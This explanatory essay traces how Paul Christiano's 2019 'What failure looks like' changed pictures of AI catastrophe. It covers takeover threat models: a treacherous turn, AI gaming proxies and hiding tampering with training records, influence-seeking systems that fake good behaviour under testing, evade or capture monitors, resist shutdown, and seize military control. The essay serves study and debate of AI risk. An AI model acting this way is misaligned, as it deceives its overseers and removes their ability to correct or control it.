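# How the 2019 essay "What failure looks like" changed the way newcomers picture AI catastrophe

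## The picture of sudden takeover that newcomers met before 2019

*What failure looks like* is a short essay about how advanced artificial intelligence could end human control over the future. Paul Christiano, then on the safety team of the AI company OpenAI, posted it in March 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. He opens with the picture he expects readers to have already, in which a powerful, malicious AI catches its makers off guard and soon gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks failure will probably look different. He describes a society that drifts as it pursues easily measured targets, and AI systems that gain influence until people can no longer stop them.

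Whether the essay changed what newcomers imagine depends partly on what they imagined before it and how settled that picture still was by 2019.

### Training, objectives and misalignment

Christiano assumes that people will build advanced AI with machine learning, the method behind nearly all current systems. Engineers set up a model, a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and choose an objective, a score that a computer can calculate for whatever the model does. The training procedure runs the model on a task, computes the score, makes small changes to the numbers that would have raised it, and repeats this, often millions of times. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions in the situations the system meets, which the engineers did not write themselves. They can see that the policy scored well, but they usually cannot tell why from the model's numbers,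 and two policies with quite different aims can earn the same score.

Training an AI requires an objective that a computer can measure, and computers can't measure most of what people care about. So engineers train on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the real goal. For example, a police department that wants less crime can count reported crimes. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano's examples were profits, website visits and presses of a button that rates the AI's work. Engineers can easily train a system on any of these, but he worried that the world would keep getting better at raising these measures without getting better at choosing good policies or working out what people want.

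In the same interview he defined alignment as building AI systems that are trying to do what we want them to do. Researchers often call this intent alignment, because the definition depends on what the system is trying to do. A medical system that picks the wrong drug while trying to help a patient recover is incompetent but intent-aligned.

Training can fail to produce intent alignment in two ways. Suppose a city trains a system to reduce reported crime, and the system learns to discourage people from filing complaints. This is outer misalignment, where the objective rewards something other than what the city wants. Even if the city somehow found a perfect measure of crime and trained on that, the system might still come to pursue some other goal, such as keeping itself in use, which would be inner misalignment. Training might not prevent this, since a system with that goal also has reason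 to score well while engineers are watching the score. The vocabulary was still forming in 2019. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, listed at least six distinct arguments for worrying about AI in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), and he labeled one of them "inner misalignment" only in a later comment there.

### One machine, very fast

The older picture starts with the question of what happens when an AI becomes good at designing AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then spot further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to build a research field around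 the idea, worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in *Hard takeoff* (2008) with a comparison to bonds. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, so the total return grows linearly. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to what they already own, so the holding grows exponentially. Human researchers already produce roughly exponential progress in technology with roughly constant brains. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would also improve the mind doing the research, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for progress to keep following the same curve. He expected that either improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or the AI's abilities would grow explosively, which he called going "FOOM". Growth slow enough for people to follow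 would require diminishing returns of exactly the right form, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky also drew on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, so there may be a threshold past which general intelligence suddenly becomes far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion.

In the comments under the post, one reader asked how anyone could rule out a takeoff lasting six months or longer if nobody can calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how narrow a target is without being able to predict the path towards it. Another reader pointed out that the constant m in dy/dt = my can take any value, so the equation contains no keyhole and no line between fast and slow. That seems right about the equation, but the keyhole comes from Yudkowsky's judgement about how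 returns behave once the loop closes, which can't be derived from the bond comparison. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued the gradualist side at length, and the institute published his exchange with Yudkowsky as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Steven Byrnes, who still holds a version of the fast view, describes the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, uses very little computing power, and doesn't care whether humans live or die. Byrnes recalls that people often discussed such scenarios a decade or two earlier.

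### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the picture of sudden takeover its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage that introduces the book's most famous idea also circulates on its own as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. It describes a scenario that begins slowly. Driverless trucks crash and a military drone kills civilians, but accidents become rarer as engineers build smarter systems. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a promising general system in a sealed environment, sees it become more cooperative as its intelligence grows, and lets it out.

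In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts to reshape the world according to its own goals. Good behaviour in testing is therefore poor evidence that an AI has good goals, since one with bad goals that was smart enough to understand its situation would behave the same way.

An AI can make this turn without having planned it from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, which at first it can do only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably, and it may hide the idea if it is not yet strong enough to overcome human opposition. In the terms above, this is outer misalignment, because the designers specified the wrong goal and the AI pursues it faithfully. Bostrom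 also considers an AI that lets its makers shut it down after a reassuring malfunction so that they will trust a successor with similar goals more.

Bostrom's term for being "strong enough" is a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book, summarises his definition as a lead in technology and other assets sufficient for complete world domination. An agent that used such a lead could form a singleton, a single decision-making body able to solve every major problem of global coordination. Speed matters because leading technology projects have historically been only a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals. A lead of a few months is enough for world domination if AI goes from modest to overwhelming within days, but if the change takes a decade, rivals stay close behind throughout.

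The reading group also published a guest dissent by Christiano, more than four years before his essay. He wrote that new technologies normally spread because a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and can usually earn more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. The arithmetic is right, since ten thousand billion-dollar budgets come to $10 trillion and the world economy at that time produced nearly $80 trillion a year. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but he thought such a jump unlikely.

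Bostrom's book also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over. Grace's summary of it in *Superintelligence 17* (2015) is mostly about economics. In these scenarios, machines that can replace workers push wages down to the cost of the machines, perhaps below what a human needs to live. The owners of capital collect all the income, and populations of people or digital minds may grow until resources run short. Grace remarked that the book's brief treatment of such outcomes probably did not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important, but a newcomer could easily have concluded from the number of pages that it did.

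### Slow and fast takeoff

By 2018 the disagreement was commonly called takeoff speed, but its terms were confusing because "slow" and "fast" had more than one definition. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists two. Bostrom's definition uses duration, so a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

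Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown around 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. So "slow" in Christiano's sense describes a world changing faster than anyone has experienced. The whole transition could take only a few years, which would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. A LessWrong writer later complained, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that the word really means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well be over at an earlier date. Another weakness of the test is that AI systems could put events beyond human control before the output statistics show anything unusual.

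Christiano argued for a slow takeoff on the grounds that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anyone builds the good one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the economy and military power. He answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to make scientific progress, whereas AI developers will optimise every intermediate system for usefulness. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist position from Hanson, but reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

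### Gradualists without a story

Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, expected advanced AI to arrive through ordinary machine learning. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that the first developers of human-level AI would probably work in a world that already contained a lot of AI almost as good. The first human-level AI could not seize every vulnerable computer on the internet, because much dumber programs would have seized them already.

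Anyone who accepts this has to give up most of Bostrom's story, including the sealed laboratory and the single machine with a decisive lead over all the others. Christiano still believed that misaligned AI could ruin the long-run future, and he could name the forces that might cause this, chiefly competition that pushes people to deploy whatever is most effective. But researchers who shared his view had no sequence of events that a newcomer could picture as easily as an AI that behaves well and then attacks.

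While at the Future of Humanity Institute's programme on AI governance, Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) in February 2019, shortly before Christiano's essay appeared, and published it on 25 May. He finds that *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in what AI can do, for three of its claims: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Christiano and Grace had dropped the discontinuity but were still concerned with alignment. In their version, misaligned AI spreads through the economy and human values gradually lose influence over events. Other writers had moved further from the original argument and focused on misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. Adamczewski judged that the newer arguments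 had generally received less detailed treatment than the old one, a gap that Christiano's essay would soon fill.

Rohin Shah highlighted the post in issue 59 of his Alignment Newsletter, *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*, in July 2019. He explained that the treacherous turn needs a jump because, without one, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and fail, and everybody would see it. He added that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the gradual argument, which involves no jump, needs only the gap between AIs and humans. He referred readers to Christiano's essay, then four months old, for the gradual argument, using its earlier title, *More realistic tales of doom*.

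Shah was not satisfied with the obvious reply to the gradualists, that people would notice misalignment early and fix it while AI was still weak. Early misalignment may be visible but hard to repair, and a system that is "aligned enough" will be useful enough to keep running. He still expected humanity to cope, but admitted that this rested mostly on a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems, because nobody had a good explanation of why the failure would not happen.

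Ngo had noticed the same change from inside the field. In the comments to *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a participant from the early days objected that many of the post's other arguments, including the fear that competition among many AIs would end badly, had already come up in early discussions, and that people had perhaps just not written them up as clearly. Ngo replied with a list of changes over the previous decade, which included less emphasis on AI that improves itself, more on what happens as hardware scales up, and a larger share of researchers who expected a slow takeoff. One possible explanation, he wrote, was that the old arguments had drawn in new people, who then disagreed with them and worked out their own. He warned that he was a newcomer and might have the history wrong. A commenter replied that the changes were real and went beyond a shift of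 emphasis.

Researchers were already leaving the sudden-takeover picture before Christiano published "What failure looks like" in 2019, so the essay deserves only part of the credit for the change. He had been arguing against parts of that picture since 2014, and he wrote in the essay that none of its concerns were novel. But the newer arguments were spread across a handful of blog posts, and a beginner was far more likely to come across Bostrom's book. Ngo's post, from January 2019, ended with a request for more descriptions of how people might deploy advanced AI and what could then go wrong, and Christiano posted his essay two months later.

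## What the essay argues, step by step

Christiano's essay has two parts. Part I is about the drift towards measurable targets, which he calls "going out with a whimper". Part II is about AI systems that seek influence, and he calls its ending "going out with a bang".

Both parts of *What failure looks like* describe a world in which researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, and the essay gives no estimate of how likely that is. Both parts also assume that companies and governments deploy AI fairly broadly before anything goes badly wrong. Faster AI progress leaves less time for that deployment, so if takeoff is fast enough, Christiano expects something closer to the older picture of sudden takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory. Slower progress would make the problems less severe, but he writes that he is scared even if people have several years.

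In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) points out that Christiano also assumes, without saying so, that AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy. Clarke inferred this from one of Christiano's comments and from the story itself, in which AI runs corporations, law enforcement and legislation.

### Trial and error favours what people can measure

Clarke restated Part I as a series of claims. With the repair of proxies added, the argument runs like this:

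1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure easily and soon.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between those goals and all others.
3. Companies and governments use this power by giving AI proxies for what they want.
4. When a proxy goes wrong, people notice and repair it, and for a while this works.
5. As the world grows more complex, people need AI to do the repairs as well, and that AI also has to learn from a proxy.
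6. Human reasoning loses its hold on where society is going.

Christiano illustrates the opening claim with an election. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find actions that will lead him to vote for her. But a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because nothing Bob does in the next week shows whether he decided well. The friend has to understand the question, and can learn from experience only by knowing how to interpret it.

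Many other goals come in pairs like this, with one easier to measure than the other. An adviser can make someone feel less uncertain without adding to what they know. A government can raise citizens' reported satisfaction without improving their lives, and an investor can grow richer on paper while losing control over actual resources. Existing institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens this preference because it lets people test an enormous number of strategies, which helps most when a computer can score the results. People may get no worse at pursuing the goals that are harder to measure, but their reasoning will have less and less influence compared with methods that improve by trial and error.

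Ngo questioned this in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), arguing that an AI with a detailed understanding of the world would not need trial and error because it would know what it was doing. Christiano agreed about the AI in the comments, but said he meant trial and error by people, who choose which system to run by its results because they don't understand how it works inside. They can choose well this way only when they can check those results.

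Ngo also doubted that organisations pursuing easily measured goals would outcompete the others, since a firm that maximises revenue growth, for instance, is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that making money and surviving over the long term are also easy to measure. If so, Ngo's sustainable firm fits Part I quite well, because it still pursues money over a longer period.

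### A city that wants fewer crime reports

In one of his pairs, Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a city has 100 crimes a month and victims report half of them, so the police see 50 reports. The police department asks an AI system to find whatever strategy reduces the number of reports.

| Strategy | Crimes | Share that victims report | Reports |
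|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better policing | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Discouraging complaints | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Best result of a wider search | 120 | 20% | 24 |

If the system can only change how officers patrol, it chooses better policing and the city is safer. If it can also change how the department handles complaints, it discourages people from making them, and the city has as much crime as before. If it can search more widely still, it finds a strategy that scores better than both. Perhaps it takes detectives off their cases to persuade victims that reporting is pointless, so crime rises by a fifth while reports fall by more than half.

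The search works correctly at every stage. The number of reports equals the number of crimes multiplied by the share that victims report, so a strategy can lower reports by reducing either. If half of all victims still report, the department would have to cut crimes to 48 to get down to 24 reports by honest policing, and talking victims out of reporting could be much easier.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They added that the effect matters more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why AI makes it especially important. Christiano makes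 nearly the same point when he claims that machine learning widens the gap.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents from the month before Christiano's essay, explains the mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the proxy doesn't match the goal perfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. The extremal kind appears when hard optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. It is harder to anticipate because the proxy works well in all the typical cases.

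*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of what happens when AI systems are trained hard against a proxy, gives a good example of the causal kind. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. The invented city mostly has this problem, since crime causes reports, and a system that acts directly on the reports doesn't reduce crime. In the adversarial kind, the AI manipulates the proxy. The study's models were too weak to do that, and the paper warns that its results may no longer hold once AI systems can.

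In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Discouraging complaints illustrates the weak law, and the wider search illustrates the strong one. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, especially on how common very large discrepancies are. In the city, the discrepancy is the number of unreported crimes, which falls from 50 to 45 under better policing, then rises to 70 and finally to 96. If a few strategies have enormous discrepancies, a search that keeps only the best scores will tend to find those strategies before it finds any that greatly reduce crime.

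These proofs started from simplifying assumptions, among them that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They found that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when very large values of both the goal and the discrepancy are rare. For the case where large discrepancies are common, they constructed an example in which over-optimisation occurs. Goodhart's law therefore holds only under some conditions, and Part I's argument requires the harmful version to hold for the things society cares about most. Christiano doesn't argue for this mathematically, but his examples mostly involve manipulating people and hiding information, which do seem like easy ways to create a very large discrepancy.

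Police forces have gamed crime figures without AI. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, and which affects promotion and pay. In one year the reported crime rate in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true drop was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. Although crime fell even by the officers' account, Clarke finds it plausible that the pressure on them led to unrecorded crimes and unjust targeting, which made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

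AI systems now do the same on a small scale. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning with a proxy for good legal answers. After training, the model gave longer answers with more citations and jargon, and it avoided committing to a conclusion. The proxy score rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell, and the paper found the effect in every task it tested. Someone who judged the model by how much it sounded like a lawyer would have thought it was improving.

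Ngo objected to the police example in particular. He argued that reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year, so a system that learned from quick feedback would not obviously learn to pursue the year-long goal. Christiano answered that developers will push towards longer periods because the short versions of such tasks are useless, and that collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic to him.

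Ngo also distinguished the cheap measurements developers can use in training from the slower, more expensive ones they can use to judge how well a deployed system is working. The city might train its system on complaint counts and then check the results with a careful survey of residents. If the system had never trained on the survey, its training would not have rewarded it for gaming the survey. Christiano accepted the distinction but expected a smaller gap, because developers will look for training methods that also produce good results on the expensive measurements, which makes the survey another target. Neither could settle how systems would generalise from one kind of measurement to the other, and Christiano called such questions wide open.

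### Companies, investors, police and laws

Christiano describes how institutions' proxies diverge from what people wanted. Companies serve consumers as measured by profit, but eventually the most profitable strategies are mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. Legislators back laws that seem to address real problems, but eventually this means weakening people's ability to see the problems while telling them increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going.

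The investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something in the world, their advisers find it easier to convince them that they have had an effect than to achieve one. Christiano made a similar comparison when Filan (2021) interviewed him for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. He likened the world drifting off course to the situation of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

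For a while, people can recognise when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and add rules against the worst abuses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit their training objectives, describes a similar pattern during training. At first, high scores go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training, and the model learns to look good without doing what its developers wanted.

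Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain formally why an objective might stop working as AI improves. They note that most known cases of AI systems gaming an objective have been harmless, and that engineers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They model an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. To define catastrophe, they use two baselines. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would do all it could to rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

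Under the paper's conditions, virtually any proxy of this kind leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Specifying a proxy that avoids this would take a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also avoids catastrophe, and still produces valuable results. So a proxy can serve people well for years and then fail because the system has become better at its job. But Marklund and colleagues assume a fixed objective, while the people in Part I keep revising theirs, so Christiano needs a separate reason to think that the revisions will eventually fail.

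His reason is that people will have to automate the revising. As the economy grows more complex, they can no longer work out which proxies have gone wrong or what should replace them, so they use AI for this too. They have to score that AI on how well each repair works, and the score is another proxy, possibly one covering a longer period. In the invented city, officials might respond to a scandal over complaints by training a second system to design better crime statistics, and judge it by whether the public trusts the results. The second system can raise trust without making the statistics accurate.

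Eventually the systems already in place work against any large reform, even without conspiring. If the city switched off the system that makes residents feel safe, residents would report feeling less safe, so a system pursuing that score has an incentive to prevent the change, as Clarke points out. Clarke also expects tampering to become harder to catch, because machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. People who falsify figures inside a human institution tend to get found out eventually, as happened with CompStat. Shah disagreed in the comments, saying that such systems are far easier to interpret than humans, so replacing individual people with them shouldn't make much difference. He allowed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

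"What failure looks like" argues that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people sense it, but their movements for reform lack a clear target. A state that slows down its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is divided because people really are getting richer for a while, and because there are reasonable arguments about whether AI systems pursue worse ends than shareholders or corrupt officials do. Human values end up as one of many forces shaping the world, and not an especially strong one. Readers have disagreed about whether such a world would be stable and whether humans would survive in it.

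### From gaming a measure to seeking influence

In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano said that Part I covers the case where people can get what they measure, and Part II the case where they can't. He expected real failures to mix the two. An example from the AXRP interview shows how one can turn into the other.

An AI runs the logistics for a warehouse. Records of how well the deliveries went go to a data centre, and months later developers use them to train the next version. If the AI cares more about the numbers in those records than about the deliveries, it has a reason to falsify delivery times, and ideally to replace the records altogether. Suppose it does so once, somebody notices, and the developers add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The AI could learn from this to leave the records alone and run the warehouse well, but the example is just as consistent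 with learning never to let evidence of tampering reach the data centre.

An AI that learned to hide its tampering is still optimizing only a number, as in Part I. But to keep the number high permanently, it has to control the records and be able to stop anyone who might correct them. Christiano made the same point more abstractly to Ngo, saying that a system can aim to control its sensor readings, the data set developers build from them, or the part of that data used for training, and that in the limit this "basically leads to influence-maximization".

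### Why training might produce influence-seekers

Part II also allows for systems that never pursued the measure. An influence-seeking pattern tends to expand its control over resources and decisions. Christiano's everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists in a large system, it tends to grow until it dominates the system's behaviour, unless it has competition or somebody suppresses it.

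If progress continues, machine learning will probably produce policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals. A policy whose goal is influence will perform well in training, because good performance gets it deployed and trusted, so its score won't reveal that goal.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce policies that seek influence. He fears it might because influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while the goal the system's makers intended is a narrow target. If training picked at random among capable policies, it would produce one that seeks influence more often than one that pursues the intended goal.

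Christiano is partly reassured because training doesn't pick policies at random. It modifies successful policies a little at a time, so a policy might come to do roughly the right thing early on, when influence-seeking would still be too clumsy to earn a good score. But training continues past that stage. If a more sophisticated policy still has a slightly wrong idea of its goal, training can raise its score by improving that idea or by making it slightly more interested in influence and so more motivated to perform well, and nothing in the score favours the first change over the second.

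Christiano concludes that influence-seeking would very plausibly appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it. He presents no experiments to support either judgement. In the AXRP interview, he was still cautious about the idea that systems with arbitrary goals might behave well so that training would produce more systems like them. He called this "radically more speculative" than an AI gaming its own feedback.

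### Suppressing them

If developers know about the danger and trust only systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way for an influence-seeker to gain influence. Careless testing could make the problem worse, because an influence-seeker would try harder than an honest system to meet whatever standard the testers use.

Christiano compares efforts to detect and suppress influence-seekers to immune systems. Such efforts depend on having information that the influence-seekers lack. Influence-seekers that can outthink an immune system can avoid detection and perhaps take it over. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system too, and training can then produce influence-seekers inside it for the same reasons it produces them elsewhere. The second system used to correct crime statistics in Part I had a similar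 weakness.

Little of this depends on exactly how engineers train AI. The same thing could happen inside one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents, and it matters little whether an algorithm or a team of engineers does the tweaking. Christiano suggests that it may help to avoid training large systems as a single unit, since people would then better understand what kind of reasoning emerges. But a messy world with many interacting systems also gives any influence-seekers that appear more opportunities.

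### How the failure becomes sudden

At first the influence-seekers gain ground by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to help people feel happy. Now and then one fails spectacularly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. An onlooker might struggle to tell whether a proxy had broken down completely or the system had never been pursuing it.

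People generally understand that there is a danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive, so they may not act until they get a clear warning. Christiano points out that if people stop every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one to warn them.

Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems go wrong at once. The influence-seekers had behaved well because this brought them influence within existing institutions, but now their incentives depend more on who will hold influence after a collapse. One LessWrong reviewer described Part II as the classic treacherous turn happening "piecemeal across Society". One of the main objections to this half of the essay became that so many separate systems might not turn at about the same time.

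Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a period of weakness, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. The shock pushes a few automated systems into situations unlike any in their training, and they fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which puts more systems into unfamiliar situations, and frightened people make mistakes too. Unlike an ordinary breakdown of a complicated system, this one leaves the world with many powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. He doesn't see how unaided humans could withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort beforehand to depend less on machines.

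Part II can also end without any visible catastrophe, if society lasts long enough. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, leaders rely on a complicated chain of systems to carry out their decisions. A general might one day give an order and find that nothing happens. The government would panic and try to respond, but it would have to act through the same kinds of systems, and by then it may be too late. Influence-seekers might also take over legally, or by manipulation and deception. Christiano warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely. He is more confident in the general claim that things will probably go badly if machine learning keeps producing influence-seekers and people cannot select against them.

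## The reading in which no machine seizes power

Part I of the essay, read on its own, describes a catastrophe in which no AI attacks anyone. Measurements keep improving while human intentions gradually stop making a difference. This was the first version of the essay to reach a wide audience, through an article in the American news outlet Vox published the same month. Readers can still easily come away with this version, although Christiano explained in comments in 2019 and again in 2021 that it leaves out something he expected to happen.

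### A future with people in it

The wording of Part I supports this reading quite strongly. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano introduces the first half as a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and he never mentions anyone dying in it. In this scenario, companies steal and police forces coerce citizens, but human institutions already do these things. He writes that over the short term, the forces taking control away from people look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. Looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the systems pursue, so the figures people would check first are among the most likely to look good.

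Some early readers thought the scenario resembled the present. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether it was a future AI catastrophe or a description of current events, since he thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to get anything that short-term feedback can't measure. Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing future suffering, also saw the resemblance but was more hopeful. He called these perennial problems that advanced AI might make better or worse, and said a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and didn't consider it a necessary feature of AI.

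The best evidence for the peaceful reading is the last sentence of Part I, in which our current values are one force among many, and not a particularly strong one, by the time "we spread through the stars". People would not be doing that if machines had killed or imprisoned them. Eli Tyre, another commenter, quoted this passage and said that in such a scenario it matters a great deal whether the AI systems are suffering or enjoying their existence. That question is natural if humans and machines share a civilisation for a very long time.

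In Part II, Christiano also writes that entrenched influence-seekers can cause a rapid transition from the world of Part I to "a much worse situation where humans totally lose control", so people in Part I must still have some control. But Part I itself ends with people losing any real ability to influence where society is going. The two statements are consistent only if Part I describes a long decline that the events of Part II may interrupt before it is complete.

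### Influence as persuasion

Dylan Matthews wrote the Vox article, and Carl Shulman and Christiano quoted and criticized several passages from it in the comments under the essay. Matthews wrote that Christiano's first scenario didn't precisely involve human extinction. He described it as human irrelevance, "as we become agents of machines we created". Christiano thought this half of the article was more accurate than the other.

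Matthews took "influence" in Part II to mean influence over other people. A startup founder has to win over investors and engineers, and someone who wants to pass a law has to win over advocacy groups and members of Congress. Machine learning would therefore probably produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people. In time, their incentive to expand this influence might outweigh their incentive to do their assigned jobs, which would make a terrible failure more likely. Society would have come to rely on these programs and would break down when they failed. Afterwards, the programs would still give advice, and some people would follow it.

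This reading turns Part II into something much like Part I, with persuasive and unreliable advisers in place of systems that fight for control. But Christiano's examples of influence-seeking patterns include organisms, which can expand without persuading anybody, as bacteria do. Shulman pointed out that such patterns spread by selection, and that a system has a motive for conflict with humans whenever it can gain power that way.

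Christiano agreed that Matthews had made this mistake and took some of the blame. He wrote in the comments that the word "influence" probably gives people the wrong idea and that he should change it, since he meant control of the military as a central example. He had chosen it over "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is. The essay still uses "influence". He also clarified that he was worried about people eventually coming into conflict with far more capable influence-seeking systems, not about AI becoming worse at its assigned job.

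He couldn't tell how the misunderstanding had happened. Part I suited the article's narrative better, since Part II "really is more like Terminator", the film series about killer robots. Matthews might have misread Part II and based his narrative on that misreading, or he might have started from Part I and described Part II to match. Wei Dai, who had commented on the essay early on, worried that readers would take any one vivid story to be the whole of AI risk. Vox had given its readers only the gentler of the essay's two stories.

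Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said she could easily imagine an AI takeover that works mostly through manipulation. In her scenario, AI would physically eliminate people only as an afterthought, once it was in control and had built replacements for their labour. People might even unknowingly agree to their own deaths, and any fighting might be mostly between humans. Matthews could have been right about the method, though everyone dies in Kosoy's version.

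### Who controls the armies

Shulman blamed the essay's phrasing more than Matthews. He wrote that it "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so a conflict between AI and humanity would involve military force that people could not overcome even if they united. Systems that pursued bad proxies, or influence, would control or create that force and use it to take what humans had. Shulman thought the Vox article showed how completely a reader could miss this.

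Christiano first answered that failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because it would come soon after it became possible and AI systems would have easier ways to win than a clean war. He was reluctant to emphasise this, because readers might conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem when they would only delay it. But he thought emphasising the robot army would also mislead people, since they would be in trouble with or without a literal army.

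Shulman accepted that AI could use other tools and act earlier, but replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that saying so helps people understand the outcome. He suspected that Christiano had focused so much on how the world gets onto a bad path that he had obscured where it leads.

Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He said his phrase in Part II, "lots of obvious destruction", was an understatement. He still stood by the scene in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect, and he agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. He defended Part I on different grounds.

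### The last moments when action could help

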